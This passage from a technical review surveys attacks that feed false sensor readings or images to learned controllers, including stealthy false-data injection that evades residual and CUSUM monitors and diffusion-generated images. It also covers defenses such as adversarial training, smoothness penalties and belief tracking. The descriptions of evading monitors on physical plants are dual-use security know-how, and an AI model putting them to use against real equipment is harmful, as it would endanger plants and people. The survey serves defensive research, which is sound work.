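None of these studies documents an attack of this kind on a deployed learned controller. They were not surveys of incidents, though, so this is weak evidence that none has happened.

The best-known attacks on industrial equipment targeted conventional control systems. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by altering the commands that set their speed, and it replayed normal readings to hide what it was doing. In December 2015, intruders at Ukrainian power companies cut off about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers remotely, without needing to mislead a controller.

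False satellite signals now routinely give ships and aircraft near some conflict zones the wrong position. This is closer to an observation perturbation, but the signals affect every receiver in the area and are not computed to exploit a particular policy.

A lack of known incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers run physical equipment and an attack on one might go unrecognized. A controller acting on a slightly false reading can look much like one with a faulty sensor.

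## Can the controller tell that its readings are false?

A controller can often tell, because true readings must be consistent over time. The reactor's last temperature and cooling command largely determine its next temperature, so a reading far from the predicted value is suspicious. However, some false readings pass any such check while the reactor becomes unsafe.

### Comparing readings with predictions

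The standard monitor uses a model of the plant to predict each reading. The residual $z_t$ is the difference between the reading that arrives, $y_t$, and the prediction, $\hat y_t$. The monitor sounds an alarm when

$$z_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z_t>\tau,\qquad z_t=y_t-\hat y_t$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation. A sensor whose residual normally varies little therefore counts for more. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes this chi-squared test as a natural choice, since normal residuals follow a known bell curve.

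Suppose random variations in the reaction change the reactor's temperature by 0.1 degrees per step (one standard deviation), and the thermometer is exact. With a threshold of 0.3 degrees, 0.27% of normal steps set off the alarm, or about four false alarms a day if the controller acts once a minute. If an error of 0.3 degrees suddenly appears in the readings, the monitor detects it half the time. A threshold of 0.4 degrees reduces false alarms to one every 11 days, but the monitor then misses 84% of such errors.

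Testing residuals one at a time is also a poor way to find small, lasting errors. If every reading is 0.25 degrees too low, the residual is off by 0.25 degrees at the first step but by only 0.05 degrees after that. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small discrepancies until the total is too large to be chance. Over 100 steps the average residual normally varies by only 0.01 degrees, so a lasting shift of 0.05 degrees stands out.

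The controller cannot tell from a residual alone whether a reading is false. A burst of heat that raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees produces the same residual as a reading that is falsely high by 0.3 degrees. If the controller responded to the burst by ignoring the thermometer, it would let a real deviation grow.

### When a false signal stays plausible

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a setting that favors the defender, who has an exact model of the plant, an optimal estimator and a failure detector. The plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the attacker controls only some of the sensors. Roughly, if the plant has an unstable motion that only the compromised sensors would reveal, the attacker can still drive the plant arbitrarily far from its target with almost no effect on the residual.

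Instability matters because it removes the limit on how wrong the readings can be without the monitor detecting it. Suppose the reactor's deviations shrank by 20% per step instead of growing. If the monitor caught any shift in the residual above 0.1 degrees, the undetected error in the readings could never exceed 0.5 degrees, because a larger error would either fade or show up in the residual. In the unstable reactor, a deviation can keep growing on its own. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for destabilizing a linear plant undetected through its commands, its readings or both.

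A better detector would not necessarily help. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, consider every possible detector at once. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings under attack and normal readings, taken over the whole run. Then any detector satisfies

$$p_{\text{detection}}-p_{\text{false alarm}}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

If $D$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.1, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of attacks. A larger neural network cannot improve on this, because the limit comes from the readings themselves.

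Khazraei and his co-authors apply this to controllers that act on camera images. They prove that nearly undetectable attacks exist when the plant is unstable on its own and the controller stabilizes it well enough. A plant that diverges faster is more vulnerable. A controller that corrects deviations faster also makes the plant more vulnerable, because the traces of the false signal fade sooner. For nonlinear plants, the attacker may also need an accurate estimate of the plant's true state. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) gives another sufficient condition for nonlinear plants that does not depend on the type of detector.

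Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One balanced a pendulum, and the other kept a car in its lane at 25 meters per second. They set the car's chi-squared and CUSUM detectors to a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, the car drifted to one side of the road during the attack, but neither detector raised more alarms than before it. The pendulum also reached an unsafe angle while its residuals stayed close to normal.

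The attacker in this study knows the plant's dynamics completely, can replace both the images and the other sensor readings, and can change them by any amount. The proof shows that suitable false images exist, but producing them convincingly on a real road is harder.

### Which sensors to protect

A protected sensor prevents unlimited hidden drift if it registers the unstable motion. For the reactor, one thermometer with a secure connection to the monitor is enough, because a growing deviation would eventually appear in its readings. If a plant has several unstable motions, the protected sensors must together register all of them. Errors small enough to pass for noise remain possible, and they matter most for a plant that runs at its safety limit.

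Power grids have a similar problem even without instability. The operator estimates the state of the grid from many meters and checks the residual, which is the difference between the readings and the estimate. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) explains that false readings leave the residual unchanged if they are consistent with the grid's equations. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), an attacker who knows those equations needs to alter at most $m-n+1$ of the $m$ meters, where $n$ is the number of unknowns. This is enough because the remaining $n-1$ unaltered meters cannot determine $n$ unknowns.

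With 50 meters and 20 unknowns, for example, controlling any 31 meters is enough for the attack. Protecting 20 meters prevents it if those meters determine all the unknowns by themselves. Protecting fewer can still help. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) uses the fact that neighboring points in a grid normally have similar values. In its simulations, securing a small portion of the measurements forced the attack to create unusual differences between neighbors, which existing detectors could find.

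### Learned detectors and observers

Engineers often lack an accurate model of a complicated plant, so some monitors learn what to expect from experience. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, watch the outcome of each action instead of the reading. Their signal is the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

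where $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ the return the controller expects from a state. Suppose the reactor is one degree too hot but the readings stay on target. The controller expects no cost and incurs a cost of 1, so the advantage is −1. A supervising policy learns to recognize such drops and switches from the normal policy to a second one that learns from experience under attack.

Havens and colleagues acknowledge a delay, since the controller has to receive an unexpected reward before the supervisor can react. The supervisor may also need long periods of attack to learn the pattern. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the reward, which therefore serves as a protected sensor. If the plant computes its reward from the same falsified thermometer reading, the reported cost is 0 and the advantage does not drop.

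An observer goes further than a detector by trying to recover the true state. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, 2018) does this for a simulated pendulum, using the redundancy in its measurements. The controller receives the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and their squares must add up to 1. An adversary learned to bring the pendulum down with changes to the sine of at most 0.016, which corresponds to less than one degree.

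Gupta and Yang then trained a neural-network observer against the adversary while keeping the controller fixed. They report that learned observers performed very well as long as the false signal was bounded. The observer can't have relied on the sine and cosine alone, because near the upright position a false sine of 0.016 changes the sum of their squares only from 1 to 1.00025. It probably also used the relationship between the angle and the cart's position and speed under this particular controller.

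### Small changes that stand out and large ones that don't

A perturbation budget limits how far a false reading can be from the true one, which the controller doesn't have. Its monitor can only check whether each reading is consistent with the previous ones, and errors of the same size can shift the residual in this check by very different amounts. In the reactor, a constant error of 0.25 degrees shifts the residual by 0.05 degrees, but an error that alternates between +0.25 and −0.25 shifts it by 0.55.

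*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) replaces the budget with a limit on detectability. Its attacker minimizes the controller's return while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between attacked and normal runs, as the controller observes them, below a chosen value. If the divergence is zero, the controller can't detect the attack even in principle.

An attacker who must show each state at its normal frequency can do less damage. In a one-step example, the system starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. An attacker who always displays the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the controller then sees state 1 twice as often as it should. If the attacker preserves the normal frequencies, it can reduce the return only to 1/6.

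The experiments used a detector from Haider and colleagues (2023) that learns a probabilistic model of the plant from normal runs and scores how unexpected each observation is. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a CUSUM rule and set it to raise a false alarm in 3% of runs. The table compares the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues (2021) with an illusory attack. Both attacks have a budget of 0.2 on scaled observations.

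| System | Return without attack | Learned adversary: return (runs detected) | Illusory attack: return (runs detected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) |
| Cart and pole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) |

The illusory attack usually did less damage, but the detector caught it about as rarely as it raised false alarms. Even when the learned adversary's budget was reduced to 0.05, the detector still caught it in 76% to 100% of runs. Many attacks in the literature might therefore fail against a controller with a good monitor and a safe way to respond.

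The illusory attacker had the advantage of knowing the plant's dynamics, and the researchers also adjusted its detectability limit to this detector's sensitivity. For HalfCheetah, the 0% detection rate is below the 3% false-alarm rate, which suggests that the false readings were more regular than real ones. A monitor that also flagged unusually regular readings might have caught them.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of the pendulum and the cart and pole to ten graduate students. The students marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 81% of those with the learned adversary. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the first two rates.

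### False images from diffusion models

The size of a perturbation predicts its plausibility least well for camera images. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a pedestrian visible under a layer of noise. Removing the pedestrian changes a few pixels by more than any small per-pixel limit allows, but the result can look like an ordinary empty road.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind called SHIFT. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model is trained on normal runs to produce a plausible next frame, and during the attack the policy's Q-function steers it toward images that lead to bad actions. There are two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history and might delete a pedestrian, while SHIFT-I works from the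 false images already shown, so the controller sees a consistent but imaginary drive.

The table gives the average scores of SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, in that order, when they attacked at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Controller | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method (2020) | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
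| Trained with Li and colleagues' method (2024) | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Images reconstructed by a diffusion model | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Li and colleagues' method almost fully resisted small pixel changes in Pong, but it fails when the attack moves the ball. Its training covers images close to the true one, and moving the ball shows the controller a different game situation. The last defense uses recent frames to reconstruct the true image, which works against noise but much less well when the false image already looks normal.

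Another defense tracks the set of possible true states. In Freeway, it scored 28 to 31 points under attacks with a pixel budget, but only 10.6 under SHIFT-I. Sun and his co-authors write that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than half, but against the reconstruction defense in Freeway, it cut them by 35% to 44% of the ordinary agent's clean score.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker. Two detectors that measured how much the image changed between steps missed both versions of SHIFT. They caught all the attacks that altered pixels by up to 15/255, but also missed a one-degree rotation of the whole image, so they were not very sensitive. The paper lists only whether each attack was detected, without false-alarm rates.

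A third detector, DIRE, looks for images made by diffusion models. It flagged 95% to 98% of ordinary generated frames but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering toward bad actions makes the images less typical of a diffusion model. A detector trained on SHIFT images might do better, but they did not train one.

They also describe a trade-off that helps the defender. An attacker wants false images that change the meaning of the scene, fit the history the controller has seen, and stay close to the true scene, but no existing attack does all three well. SHIFT-I gives up closeness to the true scene, so a single true image could expose it. SHIFT-O stays closer, but its images can contradict earlier ones, as when a pedestrian vanishes between frames. The attack also takes about 0.2 seconds per small grayscale image, ten times the 20 milliseconds between the actions of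 a fast walking robot.

### After an alarm

One response is to switch to a simpler controller. This helps if the false reading exploits an error in the neural network, because a linear controller has no narrow regions where its behavior suddenly changes. It helps little if the problem is the reading itself, since a biased thermometer shifts the reactor's state under any stabilizing linear controller.

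The controller can also rely on other sensors. If two thermometers disagree, something is wrong, and a third can indicate which one to distrust, provided the attacker or fault has not affected two of them. Without any trustworthy thermometer, the controller could use its model to predict the temperature for a while. In the reactor, random variations would make that prediction wrong by about 0.9 degrees after ten steps, and the error would keep growing.

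Stopping is the safest response to a detected attack for some plants, though not every plant can stop. A car can brake and a voltage controller can leave its equipment in the last position, but a drone has to land and an unstable reactor needs a separate way to halt the reaction. Franzmeyer and colleagues count every detected attack as harmless in their adjusted scores, but they acknowledge that a real system may not always have a suitable response.

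The response also has to come in time. With the equipment again limited to half a degree per step, readings that are two degrees too low take the reactor past the point of no return at the fifth step. A detector that needs ten steps to collect evidence would be too late.

If responding to an alarm is expensive, the detector needs a low false-alarm rate. With false alarms in 3% of runs and one attack in 10,000 runs, even a detector that catches every attack produces about 300 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm stops the plant, an attacker who only wants to interrupt production can do so by triggering the alarm.

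Handing control to people also has risks. Gupta and Yang cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice in the airspeed probes caused inconsistent readings. The onboard computer detected this, and the pilots had to take over from the autopilot. They acted on the corrupted measurements and put the aircraft into a stall from which they could not recover.

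## Can a policy be trained or run so that it withstands perturbation?

The first attempts to harden control policies borrowed a method from image classification called adversarial training, which perturbs the policy's inputs during training so that it learns to perform well despite false readings. Behzadan and Munir tried this on Atari games in 2017. According to Zhang and colleagues, it raised the score in Pong under attack from −21 to only −5, where the maximum is 21.

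The results were worse on simulated robots. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies while a simple attack falsified the readings in half or all of the training steps. The table shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 |
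| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 |

These policies barely learned to move, so an attack could do little further damage. A likely reason they learned so little is that a robot, unlike an image classifier, isn't given a correct label for each altered input. It has to discover good actions from its own rewards, and constant false readings make it hard to learn which action suits which state.

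The collapse was not inevitable, since in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper policies against the same kind of attack and got a clean return of 2,755. But under the strongest of six attacks, these policies scored 291, while ordinary policies scored 636. The attack used in training was weak and had not prepared them for a strong one. Later work with stronger attacks had better results, as with the retrained four-legged robot and the simulated voltage controller.

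### Penalizing changes of action

Zhang and colleagues based their alternative on a limit to how much an attacker can take away. Let $D$ be the most that any permitted false reading can change the policy's action probabilities in any state. At each step, the attack then changes the action with a probability of at most $D$, so after $t$ steps the attacked run has departed from the clean one with a probability of at most $tD$. Once it has, each reward can be lower by up to $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With discounting, these losses add up to at most $2RD/(1-\gamma)^2$. The published bound has nearly the same constant:

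$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big\}\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R\,D$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is about $19{,}800\,RD$. No policy can lose more than $200R$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%. Russo and Proutiere's similar bound has the same weakness. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to 11%. The bound is so loose because it counts every wrong action as if it caused permanent failure, whereas a walking robot recovers from most missteps.

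The bound still suggests a way to train, which is to make $D$ small. State-adversarial (SA) regularization adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for this purpose. For a PPO policy with average action $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The maximal action difference attack maximizes the expression after the maximum. Training thus repeatedly runs that attack against the current policy and adjusts the network so that the attack changes the action less. The robot still collects its experience with true readings, unlike in adversarial training.

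A noisy gradient search can find the maximum, or a calculated upper bound can replace it. In a DQN, the penalty instead applies until the preferred action's value exceeds the others by a set margin at every nearby reading.

The bound concerns the worst state, but the penalty is summed over the states the policy visits. Like any averaged loss, the penalty can therefore leave errors in rare states.

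With this penalty, SA-PPO kept much more of its return under the same five attacks. In the version with the gradient search, the lowest return under any attack was 1,403 for Hopper, 2,468 for Walker2d and 6,074 for Humanoid. Humanoid's return without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and most SA-PPO policies withstood attacks better than ordinary ones.

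Smoothness alone does not make a policy robust. In the reactor, halving the gain from about 0.8 to 0.4 halves how much a false reading changes the cooling, so the controller would score better under a penalty on changes of action. But the weaker controller also corrects the resulting deviation more slowly, so a constant error of one degree now shifts the temperature by 2 degrees instead of 1.34.

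*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* has the best recent comparison of safety violations. Fan and colleagues attacked hardened versions of the car and drone controllers, preparing the attack separately for each one. The table gives the average number of violations per episode with a budget of 0.10.

| Training | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Drone, Run |
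|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| With random noise | 72 | 47 | 259 |
| Against an attack that raises the safety cost | 65 | 43 | 108 |
| Against an attack that raises the reward | 67 | 29 | 210 |
| SA penalty, most effective version | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

Adversarial training worked well against random noise, reducing violations in the car's Circle task from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. It helped much less against the new attack, and in the drone's Run task the adversarially trained controllers did worse than the ordinary one. The SA penalty helped in every task, but it lowered the drone's clean return in the Run task from 1,137 to 553. Another version of the penalty cut that return almost to zero, and Fan and colleagues excluded that controller because a drone that barely does its task can easily avoid violations.

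### Training against an adversary that learns

Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish errors in the neural network from weaknesses in the policy, which remain even if the network is exact. The SA penalty addresses the network errors. To address the policy's weaknesses, they proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the policy against their learned attack. In each round, the policy first trains against the current adversary, then stays fixed while the adversary trains against it.

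A fixed adversary affects a policy much as a distorting sensor would. It hides the true state, so the best response generally depends on earlier readings and actions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid, where false readings repeatedly led an exactly optimal policy into a trap. A controller computed for that adversary avoided almost all of the damage with only eight memory states. For the robots, they used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next.

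The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under six types of attack, which together included hundreds of separately trained adversaries. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 7,117 → −660 | 5,687 → −872 |
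| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 4,292 → 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 4,894 → 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 5,612 → 716 |
| ATLA, memory and SA penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 6,157 → 4,806 | 5,359 → 3,765 |

Memory alone did not protect the policy. An ordinary PPO policy with an LSTM still fell to −513 on Ant. ATLA without the penalty also did badly on Ant, which has 111 state variables, so the network can have many errors that the adversary never finds. The combination did best on all four robots, which supports the idea that the two weaknesses need separate remedies.

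The SA penalty reduced the clean return most on HalfCheetah, cutting it by half. Increasing the penalty did not make up for training without an adversary. On Hopper, the heaviest penalty reduced the clean return to 1,436, and no setting matched ATLA under attack.

Training two networks against each other takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. Sun and colleagues add that such methods do not scale to images. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes a recipe that needs less computation, in which the false readings come from gradient attacks on a fixed, ordinary policy. The training loss includes the SA penalty and a second smoothness term. Engineers then keep the version of the policy that scores best on attacked test cases set aside beforehand, rather than the one with the highest clean reward. Since the source of the attacks never adapts to the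 new policy, this recipe gives less reason than ATLA to expect robustness against an attacker who does.

### Worst-case values and the cost to clean performance

WocaR, published by Liang and colleagues in 2022, replaces the adversary with a calculation of which actions a permitted false reading could trigger. It then estimates the value of a state as if the policy will take the worst of those actions. For the robot that walks beside a drop, positions at the edge get a very low value, so the robot learns to avoid them. WocaR combines these pessimistic values with ordinary ones and also penalizes the policy for changing its action in response to a false reading.

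The CAR-RL method of Li and colleagues starts from a similar equation:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s,a')\big)\Big]$$

In this equation, the attacker shows the controller $\hat s$, the controller picks the action that looks best there, and that action is valued in the true state $s'$. Q* solves the equation if no state the attacker is allowed to show can change the best action. Li and colleagues conclude that a policy can become robust without losing performance when there is no attack. In practice, CAR-RL trains the network on the largest errors near each visited state.

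A 2025 study compared PPO policies under six attacks, including PA-AD, which was not used in the ATLA tests. The table again gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,622 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
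| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 → 1,171 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,069 → 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO | 3,711 → 1,652 | 4,755 → 4,303 | 5,053 → 4,860 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

CAR-PPO was the most robust of these methods on every robot. Its clean return was lower than ordinary PPO's only on Ant, by 6.5%. Its Atari version trained in about 14 hours, compared with 20 for WocaR and 27 for the SA method.

Whether robustness lowered the clean return depends on which ordinary policy is used for comparison. The ordinary HalfCheetah policy scored 5,048 here but 7,117 in the 2021 tests, and CAR-PPO's clean return is 29% lower than the latter. The 2021 combination of ATLA, memory and the SA penalty had a higher clean return on HalfCheetah than CAR-PPO (6,157) and almost the same return under attack (4,806), though the 2021 attacks did not include PA-AD. Li and colleagues did not include this combination in their comparison.

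The theoretical argument also leaves out cases where robustness is likely to reduce performance, such as a controller that must stay further from a safety limit to guard against false readings.

Fan and colleagues saw this trade-off in the car's Run task. Controllers trained with a different safe-learning method drove more slowly and earned a reward of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster controller. They had no violations under attacks with budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, they had 29 to 68 violations per episode, while the faster controller had 257.

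### Keeping track of the possible true states

A controller can also defend itself by how it chooses actions while it runs. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, the controller never takes a reading at face value. It maintains a set $M$ of all the states that could be the true one, called its belief. In the version that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, the belief initially contains every state, and the controller repeats the following steps:

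1. It removes from $M$ every state from which the attacker could not have produced the current reading.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value among the remaining states, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. It replaces each remaining state with the states to which that action can lead.

The rule for choosing the action is

$$a=\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M\cap B(\hat s)}Q(m,a)$$

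Suppose the robot beside the drop cannot tell whether it is on the path or at the edge. Stepping toward the drop is worth 10 on the path and 0 at the edge. Stepping away is worth, say, 9 on the path and 10 at the edge. The robot steps away because the worst case is then 9 rather than 0. If it was on the path, it gets 1 less than it would have by stepping toward the drop.

The history can narrow the belief more than the budget alone would. Suppose the reactor's deviation grows by 20% each step before cooling. If the reading is 1 degree and the attacker can shift it by up to half a degree, the true deviation is between 0.5 and 1.5. After that growth, cooling by 1.2 degrees brings the deviation to between −0.6 and 0.6. If the next reading is −0.4, the deviation must also be between −0.9 and 0.1, which leaves only the range from −0.6 to 0.1.

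A patient attacker can prevent this. If every reading is exactly half a degree too low, the possible deviations always span a full degree, with the true deviation at the top. The controller never detects the attack, but it still allows for the true temperature when it chooses an action.

### Does the protection come from training or from the rule?

Sun and Zheng's method uses worst-case reasoning both to learn the Q-function and to choose actions while the controller runs. Venkatesh and colleagues separated these two uses. They trained one Q-function with worst-case values and another with ordinary values, using the worst-case rule to collect experience under attack for both. They then ran each Q-function with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary rule, which takes the action with the highest value at the displayed state.

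The table shows average returns on the 5-by-5 grid and on its continuous version. The "worst of 22" is each agent's lowest result across 22 tests, 21 against learned attackers and one without an attacker.

| Q-function's values | Rule while running | Grid, no attack | Grid, worst of 22 | Continuous, no attack | Continuous, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −687 | −744 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
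| Worst-case | Ordinary | −15 | −976 | 4.4 | −15.1 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −732 | −848 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.5 | −950 | 4.6 | −17.6 |

On the continuous grid, the worst-case rule prevented most of the damage with either Q-function, and worst-case training gave no measurable extra protection. There were only five training runs, but the rule helped in all of them. Learning from attacked experience with ordinary values, and then acting without the worst-case rule, gave about as little protection as standard Q-learning.

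The results of the 500 runs on the small grid are less clear. The worst-case rule improved the worst of the 22 results in 90% of runs with one Q-function and in 76% with the other. Worst-case training also helped, though less. But a return of −744 means the agent still wandered for most of its 1,000 steps.

The advantage also depends on how it is measured. When each rule was tested against attackers trained against it, agents whose Q-function was trained on ordinary values averaged −611 with the worst-case rule and −564 with the ordinary one. The attackers trained against the worst-case rule could see the agent's belief, which made them much stronger.

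The rule was far too cautious on this grid when nobody attacked. The agent could not know that its readings were true, and its belief still contained 3.6 cells on average. Near the bomb, almost every move was bad from at least one of those cells. About 70% of episodes without an attack ran to the time limit. In 268 of the 500 runs with the full method, the agent did worse without an attacker than against any of the 21 attackers. The Q-function was usually fine, since the agent typically reached the gold when it used the ordinary rule and nobody attacked.

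Sun and Zheng found a much smaller drop in score on Atari, where the full method scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that their own result is so bad because a one-cell error is large on a 5-by-5 map, but they have not tried a larger map. They suggest using the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the best actions have similar values. An attacker might then try to make the situation look clear, so this variant would need separate tests.

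Remembering earlier readings was essential. On the continuous grid, agents that used them to form a belief about the true state averaged 1.3 against learned attackers. Agents that considered every state within the perturbation budget but did not remember earlier readings averaged −28, worse than ordinary agents, which averaged −18.

### Stronger and different attackers

The reported robustness of the older methods has fallen as attacks have improved. In the 2025 tests on Walker2d, SA-PPO scored 4,833 under the maximal action difference attack, which its penalty targets directly, but 2,775 under Robust Sarsa and 997 under PA-AD. WocaR-PPO also dropped, to 1,064 under PA-AD. CAR-PPO never fell below 4,303, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from its developers, and SA-PPO also looked strong against the attacks available when it was new.

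In another test, Li and colleagues trained agents for the Atari game RoadRunner to withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel, then attacked them with larger changes. RADIAL, a related method, trains the network using calculated limits on how far its outputs can move.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| WocaR-DQN | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
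| RADIAL-DQN | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |

CAR-DQN did best at the perturbation budget it was trained for, but RADIAL-DQN did better at larger budgets. Pong was an exception, with CAR-DQN keeping its perfect score at all three budgets.

None of these methods is designed for an attacker who ignores the perturbation budget. SHIFT, a diffusion-based attack that changes what an image shows, reduced WocaR-DQN's score in Pong from perfect to −21. In the AirSim driving simulator, it reduced WocaR-DQN's score to about 5, while an ordinary agent scores 40 without an attack.

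Sun and colleagues also limited SHIFT to a quarter of the steps. In the video game Doom, where an ordinary agent scores 75 without an attack, the version of SHIFT that altered only the current scene left most of the defenses above 60. The version that shows a consistent but imaginary course of events still reduced a defense that reconstructs the true image to −256. This version steers the agent toward bad actions in only a quarter of the steps, but it keeps showing false images in between.

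Belief tracking has the same limit. The controller removes every state that the budget rules out, so an attacker who exceeds the budget can make it remove the true state.

### Protecting a policy without retraining

Most of these defenses change the network, so they cannot protect a frozen policy, though the training can start from an existing network. Li and colleagues took a finished DQN and trained it for another 4.5 million steps, which an operator could do in a simulator but hardly on a real plant. Engineers then have to repeat their tests on the new policy.

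The worst-case rule doesn't change the network, so Venkatesh and colleagues added it without further training to ordinary networks that balance a pole on a cart. With a budget of 0.05, these agents kept the maximum score of 500 under random noise and under an attack that tries 32 random perturbations at each step. With the ordinary rule, the same networks averaged 291 and 300, respectively. Neither is a strong attack. In a smaller test of attacks on the pole's sensors, the worst average score at a budget of 0.10 fell to 140 with the rule and 11 without it. At 0.15, the rule no longer helped.

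Using the rule on real equipment requires a model of the plant, a reliable estimate of the attacker's budget and a Q-function. PPO does not learn a Q-function, so engineers would have to learn one by observing the policy, as the Robust Sarsa attack does.

Computing time can also be a problem. For the cart and pole, the rule checks two values of each of the four state variables, or 16 combinations. This takes 1.1 milliseconds per action, about 34 times as long as the ordinary rule but still fast enough for a walking robot. For the hotel cooling controller, which has 21 readings, it would have to check about two million combinations at every step. That may be feasible with five minutes between steps, but a fast robot with as many sensors would need a cruder search.

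Filtering the readings before they reach the policy is much simpler. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on agents trained for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and for a highway-driving simulator. The table shows three of their cases. A value of 1 means that the agent's average performance over budgets from 0 to 0.05 equalled its performance with no attack and no filter.

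| Filter | LunarLander, DQN, FGSM attack | LunarLander, SAC, PGD attack | Highway, SAC, FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last 3 readings | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Median of the last 5 readings | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.32 |
| Replacement of suspicious readings | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.15 |

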